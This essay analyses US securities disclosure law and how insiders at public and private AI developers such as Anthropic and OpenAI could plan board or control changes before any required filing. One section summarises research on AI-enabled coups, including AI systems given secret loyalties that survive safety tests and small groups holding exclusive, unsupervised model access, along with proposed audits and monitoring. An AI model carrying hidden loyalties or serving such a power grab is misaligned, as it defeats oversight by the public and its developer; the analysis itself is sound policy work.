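In 2006 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard reported a director's resignation on time but omitted the reason. The SEC's *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007) sets out what happened. In January 2006 the company began to investigate who was leaking board discussions to the press, and by April its investigators had tentatively identified a long-standing director. Thomas Perkins, a venture capitalist who chaired the board's governance committee, believed the chairman had agreed to settle the matter privately, but the full board heard the findings on Thursday, May 18.

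After a heated discussion, the directors voted by secret ballot to ask their colleague to resign. Perkins objected again, announced his own resignation and left at about 2 p.m. The director they had asked to resign refused.

Hewlett-Packard announced Perkins's resignation about a day later, in a press release dated May 19, and filed a Form 8-K on May 22, two days before the deadline. The company did not mention the dispute in either document. It had concluded, with advice from its general counsel and outside lawyers, that Perkins had disagreed only with the chairman and not with the company. It disclosed the reason for the resignation on September 6, 111 days after he resigned. By then, Perkins and the SEC's staff had begun to question the filing.

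The SEC rejected the company's distinction in an order of May 23, 2007. Perkins had objected to the decision to take the findings to the full board and to the vote against his colleague, and the SEC considered both to be matters of company policy and practice. It ordered Hewlett-Packard not to break the reporting rules again. The company settled without a fine or an admission of guilt, the Associated Press reported in *Hewlett-Packard settles SEC claim over director’s resignation tied to spying scandal* (2007).

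The safeguards for directors who resign in protest have an obvious weakness, because they apply only if the company first accepts that the director's disagreement counts. Perkins should have received a copy of the company's account and a chance to answer it, but the majority he had opposed was still running the company when it decided whether his disagreement counted. He could press his case because he knew the real reason for his resignation and had a rule to cite, which he would not have had at a private company.

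Item 5.02 also did nothing to reveal the vote against the other director. It applies when a director leaves, and this one had refused.

### Proposals to cut the rules back

In 2026 the SEC proposed relaxing many of public companies' duties. In May it proposed letting them report twice a year instead of every quarter, according to the CHRO Association (2026), a group for heads of human resources. A second proposal that month would apply the strictest reporting rules to companies whose publicly held shares are worth at least $2 billion, up from $700 million but still far below the value of Anthropic or SpaceX. Both were still proposals in early September, when GableGotwals' *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* described them.

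Half-yearly reporting wouldn't change the four-day deadline, so it would hardly affect the control moves that Form 8-K covers, but it would matter more for moves that no 8-K item covers. If such a move happened in early January, investors might not read about it in a regular report until August, assuming companies still had about 40 days to file. GableGotwals expects companies that make the switch to keep publishing quarterly results voluntarily, but they needn't say in an earnings release who controls the board.

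On September 16, the SEC issued the most controversial proposal, which would abolish Rule 14a-8. The rule lets shareholders with as little as $2,000 of stock put a proposal in the company's proxy statement. Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026) reported that on August 14 SEC staff had stopped answering companies' requests to leave such proposals out. The SEC argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) adds that the rule has kept states and companies from developing their own rules.

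Critics doubt that the states would fill the gap. No state currently requires boards to publish shareholder proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*, and more than a dozen state treasurers have warned that the changes would weaken accountability. An investor petition quoted by ESG Dive called shareholders' voice one of the few ways scattered owners can hold managers to account. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reported that some market participants fear a "race to bottom" between states and that lawsuits could delay the repeal.

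Abolishing Rule 14a-8 would matter less for control moves than the controversy over it suggests. Shareholders can't use the rule to contest an election, and most of their proposals aren't binding. Abolition wouldn't delay news of a dismissal or a new board seat, but would make it harder for outsiders to press for safeguards in advance, such as an end to shares with extra votes.

Shareholders can raise some proposals at a meeting even if the company leaves them out of its proxy materials, and current rules limit when the company may vote other shareholders' proxies on them. A less prominent part of the SEC's plan could affect the outcome of votes by loosening those limits, even when the shareholder making the proposal has sent out proxy materials, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). Shareholders could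 tick a box to stop the company from voting their proxies on such proposals. If they left it blank, management could vote their shares even on a binding bylaw change that would require the board to seek approval for new seats.

On the same day, the SEC issued separate proposals to modernize the voting process. One would abolish both voluntary and mandatory notices of exempt solicitation. SEC staff have objected to voluntary notices since January, saying that people have abused them. Without the mandatory notices, a holder just below the 5% threshold would not have to file a letter urging other large shareholders to vote against directors. An insider coalition with substantial shareholdings might also benefit, though a letter to many investors is hard to keep secret.

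Another proposal would remove a delivery deadline for proxy statements that refer readers to other filings instead of repeating their contents. Companies must currently send these statements at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, before the vote. The SEC considers the deadline unnecessary now that investors can find the other filings online. Delaware law would still require 20 days' notice of a merger vote, so shareholders of Delaware companies could lose about eight days' notice. The proposal also covers information statements, but WilmerHale doesn't mention changing the separate 20-calendar-day wait for written consents.

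Companies could also reach a vote sooner. At least 20 business days before the record date, which determines who can vote, they must ask brokers how many clients hold their shares. The SEC would cut this notice to five business days. Its staff already accept less notice if the company reasonably expects its materials to arrive in time, according to the National Law Review.

None of the September proposals had taken effect by November 20, when the comment period closed and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter on Proxy Solicitation Modernization* (2026) to the SEC. The commissioners had not yet voted on them.

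The proposal that would most narrow the reporting of boardroom changes is part of a reform of executive pay disclosure. On November 13 the SEC proposed to limit the term "named executive officer" to the chief executive and finance chief, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). The SEC wants simpler pay tables, but the same term also determines whose departure a company must report on Form 8-K. Presidents and chief operating officers should still be covered because Item 5.02 of the form lists those posts separately, but it doesn't list chief scientists or heads of safety. Today, if one of them is among the three best-paid executives, the company must report their departure within four business days. Under the proposal, Item 5.02 would no longer require that report.

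## What insiders at a public company can still keep quiet

Planning a control move usually doesn't start a disclosure deadline. Outside bidders tend to start one before they can win, because they have to buy shares or ask for votes early. Insiders may need only an agreement among themselves until the day they act, which casts doubt on the second premise, that forced disclosure extends to insiders' moves.

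### When silence is lawful

It is usually legal for a public company to say nothing about something investors would like to know. The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements about important facts. It also prohibits half-truths, which are accurate but mislead by leaving something out.

Basic Incorporated made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. Its directors and officers began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering in September 1976, but Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating one. In December 1978 it announced that its board had approved an offer from Combustion at $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued, and the Supreme Court took up the case as *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988).

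The Court rejected Basic's argument that merger talks don't matter to investors until the two sides agree on price and structure. It held that the importance of the talks depends on how likely the merger is and how much it would change the company, so even uncertain talks can matter if the change would be large. A board resolution or instructions to investment bankers would be evidence that a merger is likely.

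The decision limits what a company may deny, but the company can still stay silent if it has no duty to disclose. "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5", the Court wrote in a footnote. The next day the law firm Wachtell Lipton sent clients a memo, *No Comment* (1988), on the importance of giving that answer to questions about merger talks. If Basic had given that answer from the start, it could probably have kept about 27 months of contacts secret without breaking the rule. Likewise, nobody has to disclose a plan to replace a board merely because investors may care about it a great deal.

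The footnote reappears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), which concerned a fact that the company allegedly did have a duty to report. Macquarie's storage business depended on a high-sulfur fuel oil. In 2016 an international body adopted a strict sulfur limit for ships' fuel, which the company didn't discuss in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell by about 41%.

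Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to describe this known threat to its business, so leaving it out was fraud. The Court unanimously held that investors can't sue under the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 over a "pure omission". They must identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading. The SEC can still enforce its own reporting rules, and investors can still sue if a company leaves a required fact out of the registration statement it uses to sell shares.

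If a listed company fails to report a boardroom change but makes no misleading statement about it, its main legal risk is action by the SEC. In the Hewlett-Packard case, the SEC responded by ordering the company not to do it again.

Insiders can keep an important plan quiet only within limits. They generally can't trade on it. If executives tell selected investors about it, the company normally has to tell everyone, unless those investors have agreed to keep the information confidential. Nasdaq also requires listed companies to release important news promptly, but allows delay in some cases where the company can keep the news secret and early publication would harm its plans.

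### A plan to dismiss the chief executive

Suppose four of the seven directors of a listed AI developer agree by phone to dismiss the chief executive at the regular board meeting a week later. Under Delaware law, a board acts by voting at a meeting or by the written consent of every director, so the phone agreement has no legal effect. The chief executive is still in office, and the company has nothing to report.

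The board votes on January 14. Because of the Monday holiday, the company has until Thursday, January 21, to file its Form 8-K. The concealment period could therefore last 14 days, though the company would probably announce the dismissal within hours because the staff would notice it.

If a reporter hears a rumor on January 11, the company can decline to comment. If one of the four directors has the company announce that the board fully supports the chief executive, the statement is false and probably important enough to support a lawsuit. The legal result is less clear if the chief executive, who knows nothing of the plan, says the same thing in good faith.

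State law sometimes entitles an insider to advance warning. In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), a Delaware court cancelled a share issue that two directors had planned in secret and that had ended the chief executive's voting majority. If he had known in time, he could have used that majority to remove the directors. The court was protecting his right to use his votes, not the public's right to know, and the same principle would apply at a private company.

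### Officers who agree to vote together

Forced disclosure works best against insiders when they pool shares, because the rule on groups applies to them as it does to outside investors. If six officers who each own 1% of a listed class of voting shares agree to vote together, they must file a Schedule 13D within five business days and attach any written voting agreement.

But the protection depends on timing. If the officers had made the same agreement before the company listed and bought no shares afterward, they could probably use the slower short form instead. The prospectus should describe a voting agreement that the company knows about, but an unwritten one is easy to leave out.

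The rule on shareholder groups covers only the votes insiders cast as shareholders. Four directors who agree on how to vote in the boardroom don't become a group merely because each owns stock.

Few officers at the largest developers own enough shares for the rule to matter, but Anthropic's founders are an exception. Each owns about 240 million of its ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so four of them together would hold about 960 million, more than 5% of the class. They would have to report a new agreement to vote those shares together, but they have a much stronger way to act together that doesn't depend on their ordinary shares.

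### Founders who already hold most of the votes

A controlled company is a public company in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq excuses such companies from having a majority of independent directors and from having independent committees to set pay and nominate directors. They still need an independent audit committee.

Founders usually keep this kind of control through shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg, citing the finance professor Jay Ritter, reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

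Anthropic has five classes, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as part of a "novel capital and corporate governance structure":

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | No |
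| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, from a single share | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which decides most shareholder questions and elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* still attributes Anthropic's status as a controlled company to the trust, because the trust elects most of the board. Anthropic uses the exemption that comes with this status to let its president, Daniela Amodei, sit on the committee that nominates directors.

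The founders' votes don't depend much on their wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, but Lichtenberg calculated that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the Class F share. Giving shares away doesn't always mean giving up their votes either. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to exhibits to the company's filing. Outsiders can read about these arrangements because Anthropic went public, although The Information had already reported the leaked plan for extra founder votes in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

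### If Anthropic's founders changed sides

A majority of Founder LLC's members decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four of the seven founders can control it, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority can agree, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. Suppose that a fraction p of the Class A votes supports a candidate. In a deadlock, the candidate's total is:

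49.9% × p + 50.1% × p = p

The founders' majority disappears and the Class A holders decide, although the founders still vote their own Class A shares. If four founders support a candidate and three oppose, the four win no matter how anyone else votes. If one of the four abstains, neither side has a majority and the other shareholders choose. If that founder joins the other three, the candidate loses.

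As founders leave the LLC, fewer of them are needed to control its vote. A founder can lose LLC membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). With five members left, three would be a majority, and with three left, two could direct 50.1% of the vote. The Class F share disappears only after the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow any later attempt to replace the directors through elections.

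Suppose four founders agree in March to replace one of the three directors at the annual meeting in June. They don't have to report the agreement unless it also covers their Class A shares, because Class A is the listed class and the 5% rule probably doesn't cover a vote of the single Class F share. Control also hasn't clearly passed to anyone new, since the same LLC still holds the same votes.

The first required notice would therefore be the company's proxy statement, a few weeks before the meeting. After the meeting, the company has four business days to publish the vote totals. Readers could usually work out how the Class F share was voted, but not which founders were on each side.

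More notice would help outsiders only if they could persuade a founder to change sides. If exactly four of the seven founders support the plan, they can lose their majority when one has second thoughts, so concealment is useful to them until the vote or the first public report. If all seven agree, changing one founder's mind would not stop the plan, and shareholders can do little more than sell their shares or complain, whether they learn of it in March or June.

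Founders could also try to weaken the trust instead of working around it. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That route would be much harder to keep quiet because the founders would have to ask many employees for their votes.

Meta and SpaceX have simpler arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes through shares with ten votes each, and SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Musk, as Ya Libnan noted. A person who controls a company alone doesn't need anyone's agreement, so there is no coalition that a colleague could expose or regulators could detect as a group. Zuckerberg reports his stake on the short form, which doesn't require him to disclose his plans for the board. By contrast, at least four of Anthropic's founders must agree to fill three seats, and someone else controls the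 other four.

### If the trustees changed sides

Anthropic's trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when the company filed its final prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other three trustees are the security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees have no day-to-day authority over the company, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Their power comes mainly from choosing and removing directors.

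The trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal, and a majority of them appoints new trustees, Zinner reported. They must notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, so she may learn of a new trustee before the public does.

No item of Form 8-K specifically covers a change of trustee, because trustees aren't directors or officers of the company. Anthropic has announced new trustees voluntarily. If it stopped doing so, the next reliable source would probably be the list of large holders in the annual proxy statement, which should include the trust. That could come almost a year after the change.

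Suppose three trustees decide in January to replace all four directors they elect. That decision starts no reporting deadline. On February 8 they use the Class T share to remove the old directors and elect new ones, and that afternoon the new majority dismisses the chief executive. Anthropic would have until February 12 to report these events, and the public could learn of the new board and the dismissal from the same filing. The plan would have stayed secret for several weeks, without any required public warning before the trustees used the share.

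Some of the trust's own rules may be equally hard to see. Before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that appeared to bind the trust was public, and that the trust didn't have to make public filings about them. It suggested that the documents might appear during the listing process. In October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the trust opaque.

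Trustees and managers could plausibly disagree. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about bodies that can override investors to protect a company's mission. Only three companies had ever installed one in a for-profit structure, and Fortune judged that one of them had failed spectacularly and another had had a meltdown. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

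### Sole command of the strongest models

All these cases involve votes or offices, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) considers power that comes from command over the AI systems themselves.

People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technical staff, any of whom can refuse or warn someone. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's work instead, so that a very small group, or even one person, could take over a state. Leaders might replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Developers might give AI systems secret loyalties that survive safety tests. A few people might gain exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

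Exclusive access is the hardest of these to detect through company law. Suppose an executive and four engineers at a listed developer gradually become the only people who can use its strongest unreleased model without supervision. They control the credentials and the logs, and colleagues see only the results the group chooses to share. Every director and officer stays in post, nobody trades shares and the charter doesn't change, so there is no boardroom change or large stake to report.

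One item of Form 8-K might still apply. Companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and unauthorized use of a system by staff can count. But if the executive had the authority to grant the access, the use may not be unauthorized. Even if the access was improper, the deadline depends on the company finding out and judging the incident to be material, and the five could try to prevent both.

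Davidson and colleagues propose measures that address access directly. They want developers to set rules against using AI to seize power and to enforce them on senior staff too. They also want companies to monitor how people use powerful models internally, let experts audit the models for secret loyalties, and share access to the strongest capabilities with several parties so that no small group has them alone. Finally, they want companies to tell outsiders what the systems can do and what rules govern their behavior. Such disclosures could reveal a dangerous concentration of access even if the board hadn't changed for years.

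People can disagree about how much command over a model amounts to control of the company. If the board can order the five to restore their colleagues' access, and other staff can shut the system down, the five have an advantage but don't control the company. Their position is much stronger if the model does most of the company's research and security work, because the board would then depend on that same model to find out what had happened. The larger claim, that such a group could go on to seize a state, requires further assumptions about AI's abilities and how slowly governments would respond.

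Restricting access can also be a safety measure, as when Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of the model's strong hacking abilities. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the few people with access are being careful or plotting to take control. A useful disclosure would therefore have to state how many people have access, who approved the restriction, who can lift it and who can inspect the logs.

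Current filings also leave simpler questions of authority unanswered. Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated substitute decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt the release.

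### What public status adds anyway

Defenders of the public regime can reply that event reports are only part of its value. Listed companies also have auditors, independent directors and executives who can be liable for false statements, and they attract more attention from analysts and the press. Any of these might expose a plan that the company doesn't have to report on any form.

Audits are more likely to reveal some control moves than others. Auditors normally read board minutes and ask about dealings between the company and its directors, so they have a fair chance of noticing an irregular share issue, but they have little reason to check who can use an unreleased model. Large private companies often have auditors too, because investors and lenders insist on it.

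Independent directors can ask broader questions. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A committee like this could demand a list of everyone with access to the strongest model, but it would have to know to ask, and would probably rely on staff for the answer. Boards of private companies can set up such committees too.

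Press attention is an unreliable safeguard. Insiders at Nissan, a listed Japanese carmaker, investigated their chairman, Carlos Ghosn, for months and cooperated with prosecutors before his arrest in November 2018 made the matter public.

Liability probably makes the biggest difference. A public company's chief executive and finance chief must certify every quarterly and annual report, and they risk prosecution if they knowingly certify a false one. If a prospectus describes strict limits on who can use the company's models, and those limits have already broken down, investors who buy the shares can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. An executive who would keep quiet about the five engineers may refuse to sign a false account of the controls on their work.

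The same liability gives lawyers a reason to keep such accounts vague. If a company has never explained who can use its strongest model, a secret change in access is less likely to turn its earlier statements into half-truths.

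## Why private companies are exempt, and when the exemption ends

Almost none of the duties described so far apply to a company until it enters the SEC's reporting system. The exemption for private companies goes back to the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies to register shares before selling them to the public but exempted private sales. Renée Jones (2019), a law professor at Boston College, pointed out in testimony to a House subcommittee that the Act barely explains what a public offering is, so courts had to define it.

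The Supreme Court set the main test for the exemption in 1953. The feed maker Ralston Purina had sold unregistered shares to hundreds of employees, including an electrician and a stenographer. The Court ruled that a sale is private only if the buyers can "fend for themselves". These employees couldn't, because they lacked access to the information that registration would have disclosed. The test concerns only the buyers, so a company's power over everyone else doesn't affect whether a sale is exempt.

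### Three ways into the reporting system

A company that lists its shares on an exchange must register them under Section 12(b) of the Securities Exchange Act. One that makes a registered public offering comes under Section 15(d), even if no exchange lists the securities. Section 12(g) covers companies that have done neither but have many shareholders.

Cooley GO's law firm guide *What is the 500 stockholder rule* explains that companies generally start reporting after deciding that the benefits of going public outweigh the costs. Section 12(g) is the exception because it can require a company to report even if it would rather not.

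| Route | Regular and event reports | Stake reports, insiders' trades and proxy rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listing, Section 12(b) | Yes | Yes |
| Registered offering without a listing, Section 15(d) | Yes | No |
| Many holders of record, Section 12(g) | Yes | Yes |

The second row matters because a company can sell registered bonds and keep its shares private. It would then have to report the dismissal of its chief executive within four business days, but a group of shareholders could gather 30% of the votes without filing anything.

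### How a trillion-dollar company stays below the limit

The SEC's *Changes to Exchange Act Registration Requirements* sets out the current test under Section 12(g). A company must register a class of shares if, on the last day of its fiscal year, it has more than $10 million in assets and the class has either at least 2,000 holders of record or at least 500 who aren't accredited investors. Accredited investors include most institutions and people with an income above $200,000 or more than $1 million in wealth, excluding their home.

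The company then has 120 days to file, and the registration takes effect 60 days after it files. If a private developer passed 2,000 holders in February 2026 and still had them on December 31, it would have until April 30, 2027 to file, and most of its duties would start on June 29, about 16 months after it passed the limit. If the number had fallen to 1,990 by December 31, it would not have had to file.

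Congress created the test in 1964 with a limit of 500 holders, accredited or not, which was low enough to affect successful technology companies. Google's founders wrote in 2004 that the reporting deadline had hastened their decision to go public. Facebook expected to pass 500 holders during 2011 and filed for its public offering in February 2012. Two months later, Congress raised the limit to 2,000 in the JOBS Act, a law meant to help young companies raise money.

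The change greatly weakened the rule. SEC staff found that about 87% of the companies then reporting because of Section 12(g) would not have crossed the new threshold, according to Widener Law's blog.

Congress also changed the count of holders to exclude employees who received their shares as pay in sales exempt from registration. If 300 of these employees sell their shares to one investment fund, the count rises by one. Employees do count when a company that already reports wants to stop reporting, which it can usually do once it has fewer than 300 holders of record.

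Investors who pool their money in a fund count as one holder because only the fund's name is on the company's register. In January 2011 Goldman Sachs offered clients a stake in Facebook through one such fund, but it withdrew the offer from American clients after heavy publicity. Brokers similarly reduce the count when they hold shares for many customers. Lofchie notes in *SEC Special JOBS Act Report on Issuer Registration under Section 12(g)* that the spread of this practice reduced the number of companies Section 12(g) covered, more or less by accident.

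A company must count the investors behind a vehicle if it knows, or has reason to know, that they are using the vehicle primarily to get around the limit. The SEC would find this hard to prove, because most vehicles have another plausible purpose, such as letting people invest less than the company's minimum.

Suppose a private AI developer has the following investors (the numbers are invented):

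- 40 companies and large funds
- 300 wealthy individuals, all accredited
- 12 pooled vehicles with 1,500 clients each
- 5,000 employees who received shares as pay

Of the 23,340 people and institutions with money at stake, only 352 (40 + 300 + 12) count toward the limit, so the developer could add more than 1,600 investors before reaching it. The limit does not depend on the company's value. A company valued at $1.25 trillion could stay below it with 1,999 holders, who would own an average of about $625 million each.

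### OpenAI between private and public

A company that wants to go public can first submit a draft registration statement to the SEC confidentially. SEC staff comment on the draft, and the company revises it, often several times. The JOBS Act gave this option to smaller companies, and SEC staff later extended it to all companies. The INVEST Act, a package of bills the House has passed, would write that extension into law, according to Business Law Today's *House Passes Bipartisan Capital Formation Package*.

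OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft IPO filing. It didn't have to announce this, but it expected the news to leak, according to the headline of Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) reported that the draft gave regulators details of the company's finances that the public couldn't see. OpenAI added that a listing might take a while because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

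The listing date then slipped. Altman told Fortune on September 11 that it would be "not 2026", which Estrada described as the first on-the-record confirmation. A few days later, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, reported that investors had offered to invest at a $1.2 trillion valuation, but OpenAI thought it was worth more. A company with offers like that can delay listing. In early November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). EconoTimes reported that by December 1 the target was the first half of that year.

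The draft imposes no duty to tell the public about control moves. Of the rules covered in earlier sections, the main one that binds OpenAI today is the ban on fraud, because Rule 10b-5 applies to private share sales too. The other duties would start in stages:

| Step | What begins |
| --- | --- |
| Confidential draft (since June 2026) | No public reporting |
| Publication of the registration statement | The public can read who the directors, top officers and holders of more than 5% are, how many votes each share carries and which voting agreements the company knows of |
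| SEC declares the statement effective | Form 8-K and regular reports; liability to investors for false or missing facts in the statement |
| Registration of the shares for listing, normally the same day | Schedules 13D and 13G, Forms 3 and 4, proxy and information statements, and notices of a new board majority |
| Start of trading | The exchange's rule on prompt release of important news |

Under the policy SEC staff set out in March 2025, a company must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before its road show, the series of meetings at which it pitches the shares to investors. Suppose OpenAI publishes its statement on Monday, April 5, 2027, and the SEC declares it effective on April 28. If the board removed a director on February 1 without anyone announcing it, the public might first learn of the removal 63 days later, from the statement's list of directors. The prospectus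 wouldn't have to give a reason, or even mention that the person had served. If the board instead removed the director on Monday, May 3, after the statement has taken effect, OpenAI would have to report the removal by Friday, May 7.

The company must also publish its earlier drafts. In this example, readers could compare the April and June 2026 drafts to see who was missing from the later board and whether share classes or voting agreements had changed. A listing therefore limits how long insiders can hide changes to the formal structure. If OpenAI abandons the listing, however, the drafts could remain confidential indefinitely.

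The SEC has the draft in the meantime, but that helps only a little. Its staff check whether the document tells investors what the rules require, and they cannot veto a founder's voting rights. They may not even know about a recent boardroom change, because no four-day deadline applies to a draft and the company can wait until its next revision to report it.

Listing may also bring fewer disclosure duties than it does now. In May 2026, the SEC proposed narrowing its strictest reporting rules, partly by exempting any company that has been reporting for less than 60 months, whatever its size. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a letter to the SEC that GE Vernova would get the lighter rules despite having $144 billion of publicly held shares. Under the proposal, OpenAI could use the lighter rules until 2032 if it listed in spring 2027. During that time,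 it could leave risk factors out of its regular reports, say less about executive pay and skip the auditor's opinion on its financial controls. It would still have to file the four-day event reports.

### The dispute over large private companies

Jones has criticized the exemption for almost a decade, and from 2021 to 2023 ran the SEC division that reviews company filings. *The Unicorn Governance Trap* (Jones 2017) starts with the boardroom fight at Uber, then a private company. The fight ended when the board agreed to abolish the special voting rights of Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, and other early investors. Jones argues that investors had trusted founders too much and that Congress and the SEC should close the loopholes that let "unicorns", private startups worth at least $1 billion, put off going public for years.

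This criticism is partly about control. Venture capitalists eager to join attractive deals have increasingly let founders hold shares with extra votes, typically ten per share, according to BC Law Magazine's *Taking on Untamed Unicorns* (2026). Those votes make a founder very hard to dismiss, even for misconduct.

Others focus on people who can't negotiate. Jennifer Fan (2016), in *Regulating Unicorns*, called for private companies worth over $1 billion to disclose more. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Unicorns*, large investors can demand financial information before they invest, but employees and small investors can't. Ralston Purina's employees were in much the same position in 1953. In an interview for Legal Talk Network's *We need to rein in Silicon Valley unicorns, says law prof* (2026), Jones warned that professional investors could pass overvalued private holdings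 on to ordinary retirement savers.

Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, argued in 2021 that the agency should reconsider who counts as a holder of record. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants the SEC to count the true owners. In the invented example above, that would raise the number of holders from 352 to as many as 18,340, even with staff excluded.

The SEC announced plans in 2021 to bring unicorns (private companies valued at $1 billion or more) into the public-company disclosure system, but the plans stalled amid doubts about their legality and the departure of key supporters, according to Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas. In January 2023, SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw proposed separate periodic disclosures for large private companies that raise money under Regulation D, the most widely used exemption for private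 sales of securities.

Congress has considered a test based on size. A bill that Senator Jack Reed introduced in 2022 would have covered companies worth more than $700 million, excluding shares held by insiders and other affiliates, and companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least 5,000 employees. Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Senators Introduce Legislation Requiring Large Private Entities to Register with the SEC* (2022) noted that the bill would probably have covered the fund managers Fidelity and Vanguard. At its current valuation, OpenAI would almost certainly qualify too. LegiScan's *Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act* (2022) shows that the bill died after a committee hearing.

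Defenders of the exemption argue first that reporting is expensive. In comments on the SEC's rules for the 2012 changes, one trade group cited an estimate of $650,000 a year for ongoing reporting. That is a serious expense for a company with $10 million in assets, but it would be trivial for OpenAI even if the true figure were 50 times higher.

They also argue that private companies can pursue long-term plans without worrying about a daily share price. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Preserving and Promoting the Private Company Ecosystem* warns that forcing companies to go public would threaten growth and innovation. Platt (2021) accepts that some climate startups may have "messianic" founders and investors who lack basic information, but adds that one of these companies may prove essential to fighting climate change.

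They also say that sophisticated investors can protect themselves. Uber's case offers some support, since its board and investors eliminated the special voting rights without the SEC's help, though only after a summer of lawsuits and resignations.

### Investors' money and the public's interest in control

Both sides argue mainly about whether investors know enough about the companies they fund. Someone worried about who directs a powerful AI system may own no shares in its developer. A few critics, however, look beyond investors. The Consumer Federation of America (2022) supported Reed's bill partly because some private companies have "large systemic footprints", and the publisher's description of Jones's *Untamed Unicorns* mentions harm to "the public at large".

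The defenders' arguments are much weaker for control moves. A short notice that the board had changed would cost a company very little, because it already has to record the decision. The notice wouldn't create a daily share price, so the company could still plan for the long term, though it might face other pressure, such as rivals trying to hire staff after a boardroom split. The argument about bargaining hardly applies, because members of the public have nothing to bargain with. Investors who learn of a control move usually have to keep it confidential, and some may belong to the coalition behind it.

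But the reformers' proposals don't fit the problem well either. The number of shareholders is a poor measure of how much a developer's decisions affect other people, and a small laboratory with 30 investors could build a very dangerous model. Many of the lighter proposals would also produce the wrong information. *Private Equity's Accountability Deficit* (2026), for instance, calls for significant companies owned by private equity funds to disclose their financial and operating results annually. Annual reports would also be too slow. Full registration would do more because it requires event reports and stake reports, and a company can register under Section 12(g) without listing or selling any shares.

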